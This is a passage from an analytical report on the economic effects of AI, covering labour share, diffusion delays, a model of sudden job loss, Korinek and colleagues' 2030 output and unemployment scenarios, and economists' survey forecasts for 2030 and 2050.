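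An AI investment boom could lower labour's share of income without AI replacing any workers. If chipmakers earn large profits from selling equipment for data centres, total income rises faster than wages. Changes in competition, trade and the mix of industries also affect labour's share. Stronger evidence of automation would be a fall in labour's share that was largest in the industries and firms that had handed the most work to AI, while their output held steady or grew.

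### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how slowly people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than what AI can do. In drug development, one of their examples, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. If discovery took two years and trials took eight, making discovery instant would shorten the whole process by only a fifth.

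They don't treat such delays as permanent. They ask whether companies could test some drugs in computer simulations, and whether regulators could change their procedures safely. On this view, a country could speed up diffusion by reforming its institutions even if AI stopped improving, and without those reforms a better model might change little.

The adoption figures so far support the view that new AI capabilities change ordinary work slowly. AI improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, while the share of work hours it saved rose by half a percentage point. But most of these figures cover people using chatbots inside existing companies, and diffusion could speed up for several reasons.

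AI arrives as software, often through computers that employers already own. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to Harvard University. This suggests that access is no longer a serious delay, but it is little evidence of how quickly employers redesign work. A factory owner in 1900, for example, could have bought an electric motor long before working out where to put the machines.

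AI agents could do some of the redesign themselves, whereas electric motors could not help anyone plan a factory. Connecting a new system to a company's old databases has traditionally taken consultants and programmers months, but agents can now write much of the code needed. They could also map how orders move through an office, draft new procedures and train staff.

How much AI agents can shorten the delay depends on what kind of work integration involves. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Converting a database is easy to check, but it is harder to check a decision about which of two rival departments should lose control of it, and an agent has no authority to make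 them agree. Agents are therefore likely to shorten the technical part of the delay first and leave the political part largely to managers.

New companies can avoid much of this because they have no old way of working to change. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups and have flatter hierarchies. If such companies offer the same service for less, customers can switch to them without waiting for older firms to adapt. Licences, customers' trust and the need for capital protect some older firms, so new companies change work more slowly in hospitals than in translation agencies.

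Caution also doesn't always slow AI adoption where mistakes are most dangerous, and institutions can adopt the technology without adjusting to it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks.

The evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues' view for existing large employers, where work will probably keep changing more slowly than AI does. The evidence is much weaker for the economy as a whole, because an industry can change quickly when new firms replace old ones, even if no old firm changes.

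### How steady progress could cause a sudden jump in unemployment

*Organizing Intelligence* presents an economic model of this possibility, in which firms can employ people, run copies of an AI, or both. The supply of people is limited, but firms can run as many copies of the AI as they will pay for. Both people and AI have task skills, such as coding and writing, and a separate ability to coordinate, which determines how well a firm maintains its output per worker as it grows.

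Unemployment rises gradually when people and AI work best together in the same firm. Each improvement in the AI shifts the best mix slightly, so the firm employs slightly fewer people. In one example, the AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinator, and its task skills rise steadily from 3.0. The firm's employment of specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as those skills reach about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

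Unemployment rises suddenly when all-human firms compete with all-AI firms and mixed firms do worse than either. The human firms keep all their staff as long as they can produce more cheaply than the AI firms. Once the AI firms become even slightly cheaper, customers switch to them and every human firm closes.

The paper's second example has twelve specialists, half of them coders and half writers. Each could earn 1 elsewhere, and each copy of the AI also costs 1 to run, so whichever produces more per head is cheaper. The AI's task skills stay fixed while its coordination improves. Applying the paper's formula for output gives these results:

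| AI's coordination | Output per AI copy | Output per person in a human team | Specialists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |

The first improvement in the table is twice as large as the second, but only the second eliminates jobs. All twelve specialists lose theirs because that improvement takes the AI past the human teams.

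An economy could lose human jobs gradually at first and then suddenly. While AI is bad at coordination, adding some people to an AI firm can make up for that weakness, so mixed firms do well and lose staff gradually. If AI becomes better than people at both tasks and coordination, each extra person makes the firm worse at both, and mixed firms can fall behind all-AI ones. The remaining human firms then survive separately until AI undercuts them. Imas and colleagues show the gradual and sudden losses in separate examples and say only that one could follow the other.

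"Sudden" here means that a small improvement in AI has a large effect on employment. The model doesn't specify how long that improvement takes. If coordination took five years to rise from 0.84 to 0.86, workers and governments would have five years before the jump, but in a fast takeoff they might have a few weeks. Real firms wouldn't all close overnight once coordination passed the threshold, since they have contracts, savings and loyal customers. Regulation and shortages of computing power could also hold back the AI firms.

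The model also depends on AI becoming much better at coordination, which was still a weakness in the tests the paper cites. In one set from 2025, teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work to each other. The closest thing to a jump so far has been on online freelance platforms, where work and earnings fell after generative AI arrived. A client who hires a lone freelancer can switch to AI without reorganising anything, and the freelancer has no team whose combined skills might still exceed the AI's.

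Surveys of AI use inside existing firms would give little warning of a jump, because human firms could keep reporting low use until they closed. Pay might fall first, since in the paper's general result, competition from AI firms in the same market gradually lowers the wages that human firms can afford, even while everyone keeps their job. Imas and colleagues recommend tracking firms' AI spending relative to payroll and the share of each market held by firms built around AI.

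## What would slow, middling and fast AI progress do to output, jobs and wages by 2030?

*Organizing Intelligence* shows how jobs could disappear suddenly, but its model has no dates. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a smoother process and calculate what American output, pay and unemployment would be at the start of 2030 in three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme.

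The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. It is part of Anthropic, which sells AI and so has a stake in what people expect from it. It's hard to say which result would suit the company, since forecasts of large gains could attract customers but forecasts of large job losses could attract regulators. Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft without endorsing the conclusions. Korinek and colleagues offer the scenarios as illustrations and give no probabilities.

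### How the model works

The model represents the economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Each time a task comes up, firms assign it to either a worker or capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper. A lawyer can therefore do one contract review while an AI system does another on the same day.

In this model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. It can't do the work of anyone else, such as electricians and care assistants.

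When AI automates a task, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital, however small the saving. If a clerk checks an invoice for $10 and AI can do it for $9, the economy saves $1 but workers lose $10 of pay.

Cheaper cognitive work also changes the demand for other work. If AI cuts the cost of a task by 10%, customers in the model buy only about 5% more of it, so some of the workers who did it are no longer needed. But as the economy gets richer, demand rises for the things AI can't do. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive web version of the model, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits for buildings, more projects go ahead, and builders' wages rise.

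Cognitive workers who lose their jobs move to the growing occupations slowly, because they look for work in both groups of occupations but are much less likely to be hired outside their own. Employers also cut pay slowly. Each year in the model, cognitive wages close half the gap between their current level and the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job. If that level fell 20% and stayed there, pay would drop by about 10% in the first year and 15% by the end of the second. In the meantime, employers lay off people they would have kept at the lower wage.

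How workers and owners split the gains depends on how easily firms can add capital. In the long run, firms can build more machines, and in the model the entire gain goes to workers as higher wages. Before 2030, data centres and other equipment are still scarce enough for their owners to earn a higher return. Speed affects the split because a fast change leaves less time for capital to catch up.

### The inputs

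Six inputs do most of the work in the scenarios. The values for 2030 are assumptions, though most have some basis in data:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected (*m*): share of all workers' tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (*d*): how often people actually use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (*a*), as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
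| Share automated, with the rest augmented | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A gain of 0.30 means a task done with AI yields about 35% more output for the same cost. A gain of 0.45 means 57% more, and a gain of 0.80 means slightly more than double the output.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with *m* at 14%, based on records of the work people do with Anthropic's Claude, and *d* at 10%, based on the Census Bureau's business survey. Cognitive work makes up 62.4% of all work, so an *m* of 14% means AI could already affect about 22% of cognitive work in mid-2026. By 2030 that share reaches 32% in the modest scenario, 48% in the substantial one and 80% in the extreme one.

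About half of conversations with Claude in its chat app already look like automation, as do about three quarters of its uses inside other companies' software. The modest scenario assumes that new tasks appear as they did between 1987 and 2017, when the American economy created about one for every two it automated. In the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation.

An ease of 0.17 means that an unemployed cognitive worker is 17% as likely to get a job as an electrician or carer as someone from those occupations. This matches American data from 2010 to 2019. The faster scenarios use lower values partly because only 10% of managers and professionals who find work after unemployment leave cognitive occupations, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. Korinek and colleagues also expect switching to be harder when many people try it at once.

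### From tasks to output

Multiplying *m* by *d* gives the share of all workers' tasks that people or firms carry out with AI in 2030. Multiplying that by the gain per task, and then by the 60% of national income that pays for workers' tasks, gives the approximate rise in productivity:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Approximate productivity gain (0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*) | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
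| Productivity gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

The shortcut works well for small gains but slightly overestimates large ones. It leaves out the share automated because a task that becomes 30% cheaper adds the same amount to productivity whether or not a person still does it, though that share does affect who gets the money.

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes capital more profitable, so firms build more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so this adds roughly 5.5% to output. Together with the 3.1% productivity gain, that comes close to the 8.3% rise in GDP.

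Because the inputs multiply, moderate disagreements about each one lead to a very large disagreement about the economy. In the extreme scenario, *m* is 2.5 times as large as in the modest one, *d* is 3 times as large and *a* is 2.7 times as large, so the gain in GDP is 20 times as large.

### Results for 2030

The main results in Korinek and colleagues are:

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
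|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
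| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Most people would hardly notice the modest scenario, because its growth rate is close to the 2.5% that the median economist expected in a forecasting survey. The substantial scenario would be a historic boom, since growth during the dot-com years peaked at 4.7% in 1999, but its unemployment would be unremarkable. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would exceed its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, which was slightly under 10%.

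The wage figures compare each scenario with a baseline in which pay grows by 1.67% a year. Anthropic describes cognitive wages in the substantial scenario as essentially flat, but that means flat relative to the baseline, so a typical office worker would still earn almost 6% more after inflation than in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, the same worker would earn about 6% less than in mid-2026, while an electrician would earn about 40% more.

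In the substantial scenario, about 25 of every 1,000 American workers have to leave cognitive work by 2030. By then, about 18 of them have found work in other occupations and seven haven't. In the extreme scenario, nearly 140 of every 1,000 lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to NPR's September 2026 report on the model.

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter but output rises by a third, so workers' total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60 of output without AI). Owners of capital receive 81% more. The total pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and other occupations together gain nearly the same amount of money.

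Transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore their lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues point out that this wouldn't happen automatically. When competition from Chinese imports badly hurt some American regions, most of the people who lost out never received compensation.

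### Is the extreme scenario a fast takeoff?

In the extreme scenario, growth of 15.4% a year doubles the economy in about four and a half years, slightly too slow to meet Christiano's test, which requires a doubling within four years. (Korinek and colleagues use a continuously compounded rate, equal to about 16.6% in ordinary annual terms, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.154 = 4.5 years.) The test, as AI Impacts quotes it, also concerns world output, while the model covers only the United States. World output would take longer to double unless other countries sped up just as much.

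The American economy also reaches this pace only in 2029, and it grows by about 40% in total from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. If growth kept rising gradually after that, output could double over a four-year period well before it doubled in a single year. A scenario that its creators call extreme could then be the start of a *slow* takeoff by Christiano's definition.

*Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an essay in which Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth over the next decade. They calculate that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world a hundred times richer in 30 years. The extreme scenario reaches that growth rate in its final year.

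The scenario doesn't assume 30 years of such growth, so the hundredfold figure is a weak objection to it. Moll's list of the conditions it would need is a better one. These include automation spreading far faster than it ever has, enough demand for all the new output, and AI that improves itself through automated research. Anthropic accepts that the extreme scenario would probably need self-improving AI and quick adoption. Quick adoption looks especially hard to achieve, because use would have to rise from 10% to 60% of the tasks AI can affect in three and a half years.

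Other models have produced even faster growth. Epoch AI's GATE model gave growth of 23% for 2027 under its default settings, but Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this far too aggressive to be plausible.

### How much of the difference is due to speed?

The three scenarios differ in both the speed of AI progress and how disruptive it is. In the faster ones, AI can do more, people use it for more and each use saves more. AI also replaces workers more often, leads to fewer new tasks and leaves displaced workers with worse chances of changing occupation, which Korinek and colleagues together call disruptiveness. Speed and disruptiveness don't have to rise together, since AI could improve very quickly and mostly help people do their jobs, or improve slowly and mostly replace them.

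The paper's formula for employment makes it possible to separate the two. It gives the share of cognitive jobs that would be gone once everyone had finished moving between occupations. Applying it to mixed cases produces these losses:

| Cognitive jobs lost | Half of AI use automated, one new task for every two automated | 90% of AI use automated, no new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Modest *m*, *d* and *a* | 0.8% | 2.3% |
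| Extreme *m*, *d* and *a* | 8.6% | 23.4% |

Faster progress and adoption multiply job losses by ten or eleven, and greater disruptiveness multiplies them by a little under three, so speed matters more over the range the scenarios cover. But if AI in the extreme scenario had automated the same share of its tasks as in the modest one, and created new tasks at the same rate, the economy would have lost about 9% of cognitive jobs instead of 23%. Unemployment would also have been lower, especially if displaced workers had kept their normal chances of switching.

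In the faster scenarios, AI also gets further by 2030. It does about seven times as much work that year in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so comparing the two can't show whether reaching the *same* point sooner does more harm. Testing that requires a different kind of model, such as one in which displaced workers queue for retraining.

### What the model leaves out

For anyone choosing a trade, the model's most important assumption is that robots won't rapidly get better at physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because of this assumption. Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third in the extreme scenario because AI raises demand for builders, nurses' aides and mechanics but can't replace them. If robots could do some of that work, those wages would rise less and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

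The model also assumes that someone buys everything the economy can produce, which Nolan raises as a weakness. People who lose their jobs spend less, and this can lead shops and restaurants to lay off staff. This effect matters little when unemployment is 4.6%, but it could make a rate of 11.9% considerably worse. For now the model may instead underestimate demand, because it also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres.

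AI barely speeds up research in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Research spending takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI increases it only by making the economy bigger. New ideas also don't make AI better in the model. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the assumed values of *m*, *d* and *a*, so the model can show what fast progress would do to jobs but not whether progress will be fast. Korinek also helped write *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, whose model includes much stronger feedback. The newer paper describes its research effects as probably a lower bound.

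The model assumes that young people enter cognitive and other occupations in fixed proportions, regardless of pay or job prospects. In reality, students can choose nursing over accountancy, and older accountants can retire, so cognitive employment could shrink with less unemployment than the model predicts. On the other hand, the model assumes that a displaced software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an experienced electrician's wage. Research that Korinek and colleagues cite finds that displaced workers usually lose 10% to 20% of their pay when they find new jobs.

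Anthropic acknowledges that some economists who read the draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all. The answer depends heavily on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. If a 10% fall in the cost of legal advice led clients to buy 15% more of it, AI that helped lawyers work faster would increase the number of lawyers. In the model, a 10% fall in price raises purchases by only 5%, which is near the lower end of published estimates, and the paper's robustness checks don't vary this figure.

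### How firm are the wage and unemployment figures?

Korinek and colleagues did vary two other uncertain numbers. One is how quickly cognitive wages adjust, and it makes an enormous difference to the extreme scenario:

| How quickly cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment | Total unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
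| Half of the gap each year (standard) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

If employers can cut pay at once, nearly every cognitive worker keeps a job or finds another, but at wages more than 40% lower. If pay hardly moves, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, but those who keep their jobs lose nothing. Existing evidence doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. Employers rarely cut the pay of current staff, which supports the second case (the bottom row), but wages for new hires adjust quickly. The headline figure of nearly 18% unemployment is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that cognitive workers would lose heavily, through lower pay or unemployment.

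The average wage also depends on how readily firms can add capital. In the standard version, each 1% rise in the return on capital increases the amount of capital by 3%. If the increase is only 1%, for example because chips and power stations take years to build, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% below its no-AI level instead of 9.7% above. If firms can get unlimited capital at the usual cost, the average wage is 30.1% above that level. GDP rises in all three cases, by 21% when capital responds least, 32% in the standard version and 43% when capital is unlimited.

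Workers as a group can do worse with middling progress than in the extreme scenario, because AI that takes over many tasks but is only somewhat better at them creates less new wealth to share. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's *m*, *d* and *a* with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's automation, lack of new tasks and difficulty of switching. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income was about 7% lower. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would have taken 84% of the economy's gain, compared with about a third in the extreme scenario.

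### When could anyone tell the scenarios apart?

The scenarios all start from the same readings and separate slowly. Applying the paper's curves for *m* and *d* gives the share of workers' tasks done with AI at each date:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
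| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

The modest and extreme scenarios differ by only one percentage point at the start of 2027. Existing surveys can't measure AI use that precisely, since the one-point drop in generative AI's share of work hours between spring and August 2026 may be noise. All three scenarios predict today's calm figures for jobs and productivity, so those figures aren't evidence that AI's effects will stay small.

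The starting point may also be too low. American workers already spent 5.3% of their hours using generative AI in August 2026, while the modest scenario has AI involved in only 4% of tasks by 2030. The two measures differ, since an hour spent with a chatbot includes plenty of human work. But some economists who commented on the draft also said the modest scenario understates what is already visible.

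According to Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects it to become clear in the next year or two how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. An unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs. The share of work people do with AI may be a useful sign to watch, because in the table's extreme scenario it more than triples between mid-2026 and mid-2027, well before most of the job losses.

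Only changes within a single series of the labour share are comparable, because official series define workers' income in different ways and the model starts from a conventional round figure of 60%. Brown reports that the share reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. That is below the 56.1% that the substantial scenario gives for 2030, but it doesn't mean that the economy has overtaken that scenario. A fall of four points in four years would be a strong signal, because the American labour share took about four decades after 1980 to fall by slightly more than that.

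### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to find out which scenario matches ordinary people's expectations. Morning Consult asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how widely people would use AI, whether AI would work alone, how much time it saves and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

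Opinions about AI's abilities varied widely. About a quarter of adults thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 52% expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Asked about a Nobel-level discovery, 39% expected AI to be able to make one by 2030 and 40% answered "never".

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, people to use it for 40% of what it can do, and a displaced worker to take about eight months to find a new job. Korinek and colleagues fed each person's answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. For the middle half of respondents, the model's GDP gains ranged from 3% to 19%. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

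Respondents never forecast GDP or unemployment, so the 8.6% gain should not be read as the public's expectation. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for the calculation, partly because the survey asked half the sample about 2027 instead of 2030. The question about time saved also concerned *today's* AI, but the model applied the answers to 2030. This could make people who expect AI to improve a great deal seem more cautious than they are.

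Judging by the eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030. But the median worker said that 27% of their own working hours went to tasks that AI would do about as well as they could by then. Applied to all cognitive work, that would put *m* at about 17%, lower than in the modest scenario. Either people underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, or they know about parts of their work that the eight tasks don't cover.

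## Why do economists expect modest change even if AI advances rapidly?

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for probabilities as well as forecasts, whereas Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely their scenarios are.

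The survey took about eight hours to complete. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, only two of whom came from a list of Nobel laureates and other very prominent economists. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so they gave extra weight to the under-represented groups, but this changed the results little. People willing to spend a working day on questions about AI may still differ from their peers.

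### Three levels of AI by 2030

Respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Rapid improvements to solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
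| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Load one in any American home, without help | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An ability counts in these scenarios only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay in 2025. It counts even if nobody uses it, because the scenarios describe only what AI can do, and respondents had to estimate how widely it would be used. Each scenario's probability is the estimated chance that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose it as the closest match.

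AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16%, only slightly more than the economists did. The public gave it 18% and the superforecasters 13%.

### What the economists forecast

Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, allowing for all their uncertainty about AI, and then forecasts that assumed each scenario. These are the median economist's answers:

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
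|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

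The growth figures are averages for 2025–29 and 2045–49. Even the overall forecast of 2.5% is a little high by official standards, since eight of nine comparable forecasts for 2025–29 are between 1.9% and 2.1%.

Karger and colleagues calculate that an extra percentage point of growth would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast, if growth changed smoothly in between. But growth of 3.5% would still be below the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973. The richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Economists also expect the typical household to be better off, with a median income in 2050 of $100,000 in the rapid scenario and about $93,000 overall, in 2023 dollars.

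Labour force participation falls partly because the population is ageing. To estimate how much of the fall is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared the 2050 forecast under rapid AI progress with the one under slow progress, which was 59.2%. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people at today's population, which they round to 10 million.

The economists were more uncertain than their median forecasts suggest. Respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist's range for growth was 1.2% to 5.5% in 2025–29 and 1.0% to 7.0% in 2045–49. For participation in 2050, it was 45.5% to 61%. The economists' answers, pooled by Karger and colleagues, imply roughly a one in seven chance that participation would fall below 45%. One economist gave 20% growth as the best case for 2050 and −100%, the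 end of all economic activity, as the worst.

### Retraining and basic income

Economists didn't expect government programmes to change these figures much. The survey described a retraining scheme that would pay displaced workers' course fees, up to $25,000 a year for two years. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the scheme to raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, and annual growth by 0.2 points. About 72% of the economists supported it, but several doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new work faster than people did.

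The median economist expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax, to have no effect on growth and to lower labour force participation by two percentage points. Among economists, 37% supported the policy and 38% opposed it, while 48% of the public supported it. The two groups disagreed most about a government job guarantee, which 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported. Economists still expected the guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy in the survey.

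### What do forecasters disagree about?

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread, in economists' forecasts of growth for 2025–29:

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
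| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Differences between AI scenarios explain only about 5% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts, and almost all of that 5% comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will occur. Disagreement among economists about AI capabilities accounts for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounts for about fifty times as much. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a summary that mistakenly attributes the 5% to disagreement about capabilities.

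The result supports Karger and colleagues over Cunningham, but it partly restates economists' expectation that rapid AI will have a small effect. The rapid scenario has a 14% chance and raises expected growth by one percentage point, so it adds 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, to the variance. That is about 5% of the total, which is about 2.2. If economists had expected rapid AI to raise growth by five points, it would have added 3.0, more than all other sources of variance combined.

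The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, although economists disagreed considerably about which was more likely. Separating them would attribute only about three more percentage points of the variance to differences between scenarios, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%.

Economists who thought the rapid scenario relatively likely didn't expect more growth from it than the others did. Their overall growth forecast was higher, at 2.6% compared with 2.2%, but when told to assume rapid progress, they forecast 3.3% and the others forecast 3.5%. The economists differed more clearly over the effects of rapid progress than over its likelihood. Nearly a quarter expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 in the rapid scenario, and their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for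 the rest.

### The economists' reasons

In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. One pointed out that the median manufacturer took fifty years to switch to electricity, and expected AI to spread faster, but not fast enough to transform the economy within five years.

Economists also pointed to physical shortages. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, so capable software could exist long before there was enough equipment to run it everywhere. They expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of AI's benefit. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

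Others questioned how much of AI's benefit would show up in GDP. If AI makes a medical diagnosis much cheaper, patients gain but the measured value of diagnosis can fall. An economist who forecast growth of only 1.5% by 2030 added that if most of the gains went to the rich, there might not be enough demand for what AI could produce.

GDP growth can miss large changes in people's lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from the institute's regular panel of experts. They suggest that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent over a million deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. Such a world would be very different from today's even if its economy grew by 3.5% a year.

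### Do economists underrate rapid AI?

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, because in the rapid scenario AI reaches its full ability only at the end of 2030, and the first growth forecast stops at the start of that year. Slow adoption is a much weaker reason to expect modest growth in the late 2040s. By then employers would have had about fifteen years to adopt robots that can do almost any factory job and AI that outperforms every freelance programmer and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive.

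The forecasts for total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment, are even harder to explain. In the rapid scenario, economists expect it to rise by 2.5% a year in 2045–49, compared with about 2% a year after the Second World War. Yet in this scenario AI compresses years of research into days or months, and economists named research as the area where AI could add most to growth.

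Rapid AI progress and modest growth forecasts could both be right if the economy boomed in the 2030s and the boom faded by 2045. The survey would have missed such a boom because it covered only 2025–29 and 2045–49. One respondent argued for this possibility, reasoning that growth is fastest while firms are adopting a technology and slows once most of them have it. But AI that keeps inventing new technologies would keep giving firms something new to adopt.

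Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past trends, since the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question. Many also seem to have imagined a weaker version of the rapid scenario. Those who departed from its description usually assumed that AI would be better at cognitive tasks but that robots would be less capable. If robots lag, physical work limits how fast the economy can grow, which makes a forecast of 3.5% growth easier to defend.

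Other groups didn't expect explosive growth either. For 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, the median growth forecast was 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts, and no group came near the 30% that some researchers have discussed. The superforecasters' agreement supports the economists only modestly, because most superforecasters earned the title in tournaments about geopolitical events, not by predicting economies twenty years ahead.

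The economists' forecast for this decade is therefore reasonable, but their forecast for the late 2040s looks too low given the AI the scenario describes. The exception would be if regulation, shortages or a preference for human work kept that AI out of much of the economy for a very long time.

### Why does the task-based model grow so much faster?

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches growth of over 15% by the start of 2030, and the economists' rapid scenario gives 3.3%. Much of the difference comes from dates. The higher figure is for the final year alone, while the economists forecast an average over five years, including 2025 and early 2026, when AI's effects were small. If the economy grew by 2.4% a year until the model starts in mid-2026, the three scenarios have these averages for 2025–29:

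| Model scenario | Average growth | Survey scenario | Median economist's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.5% | Slow | 2.0% |
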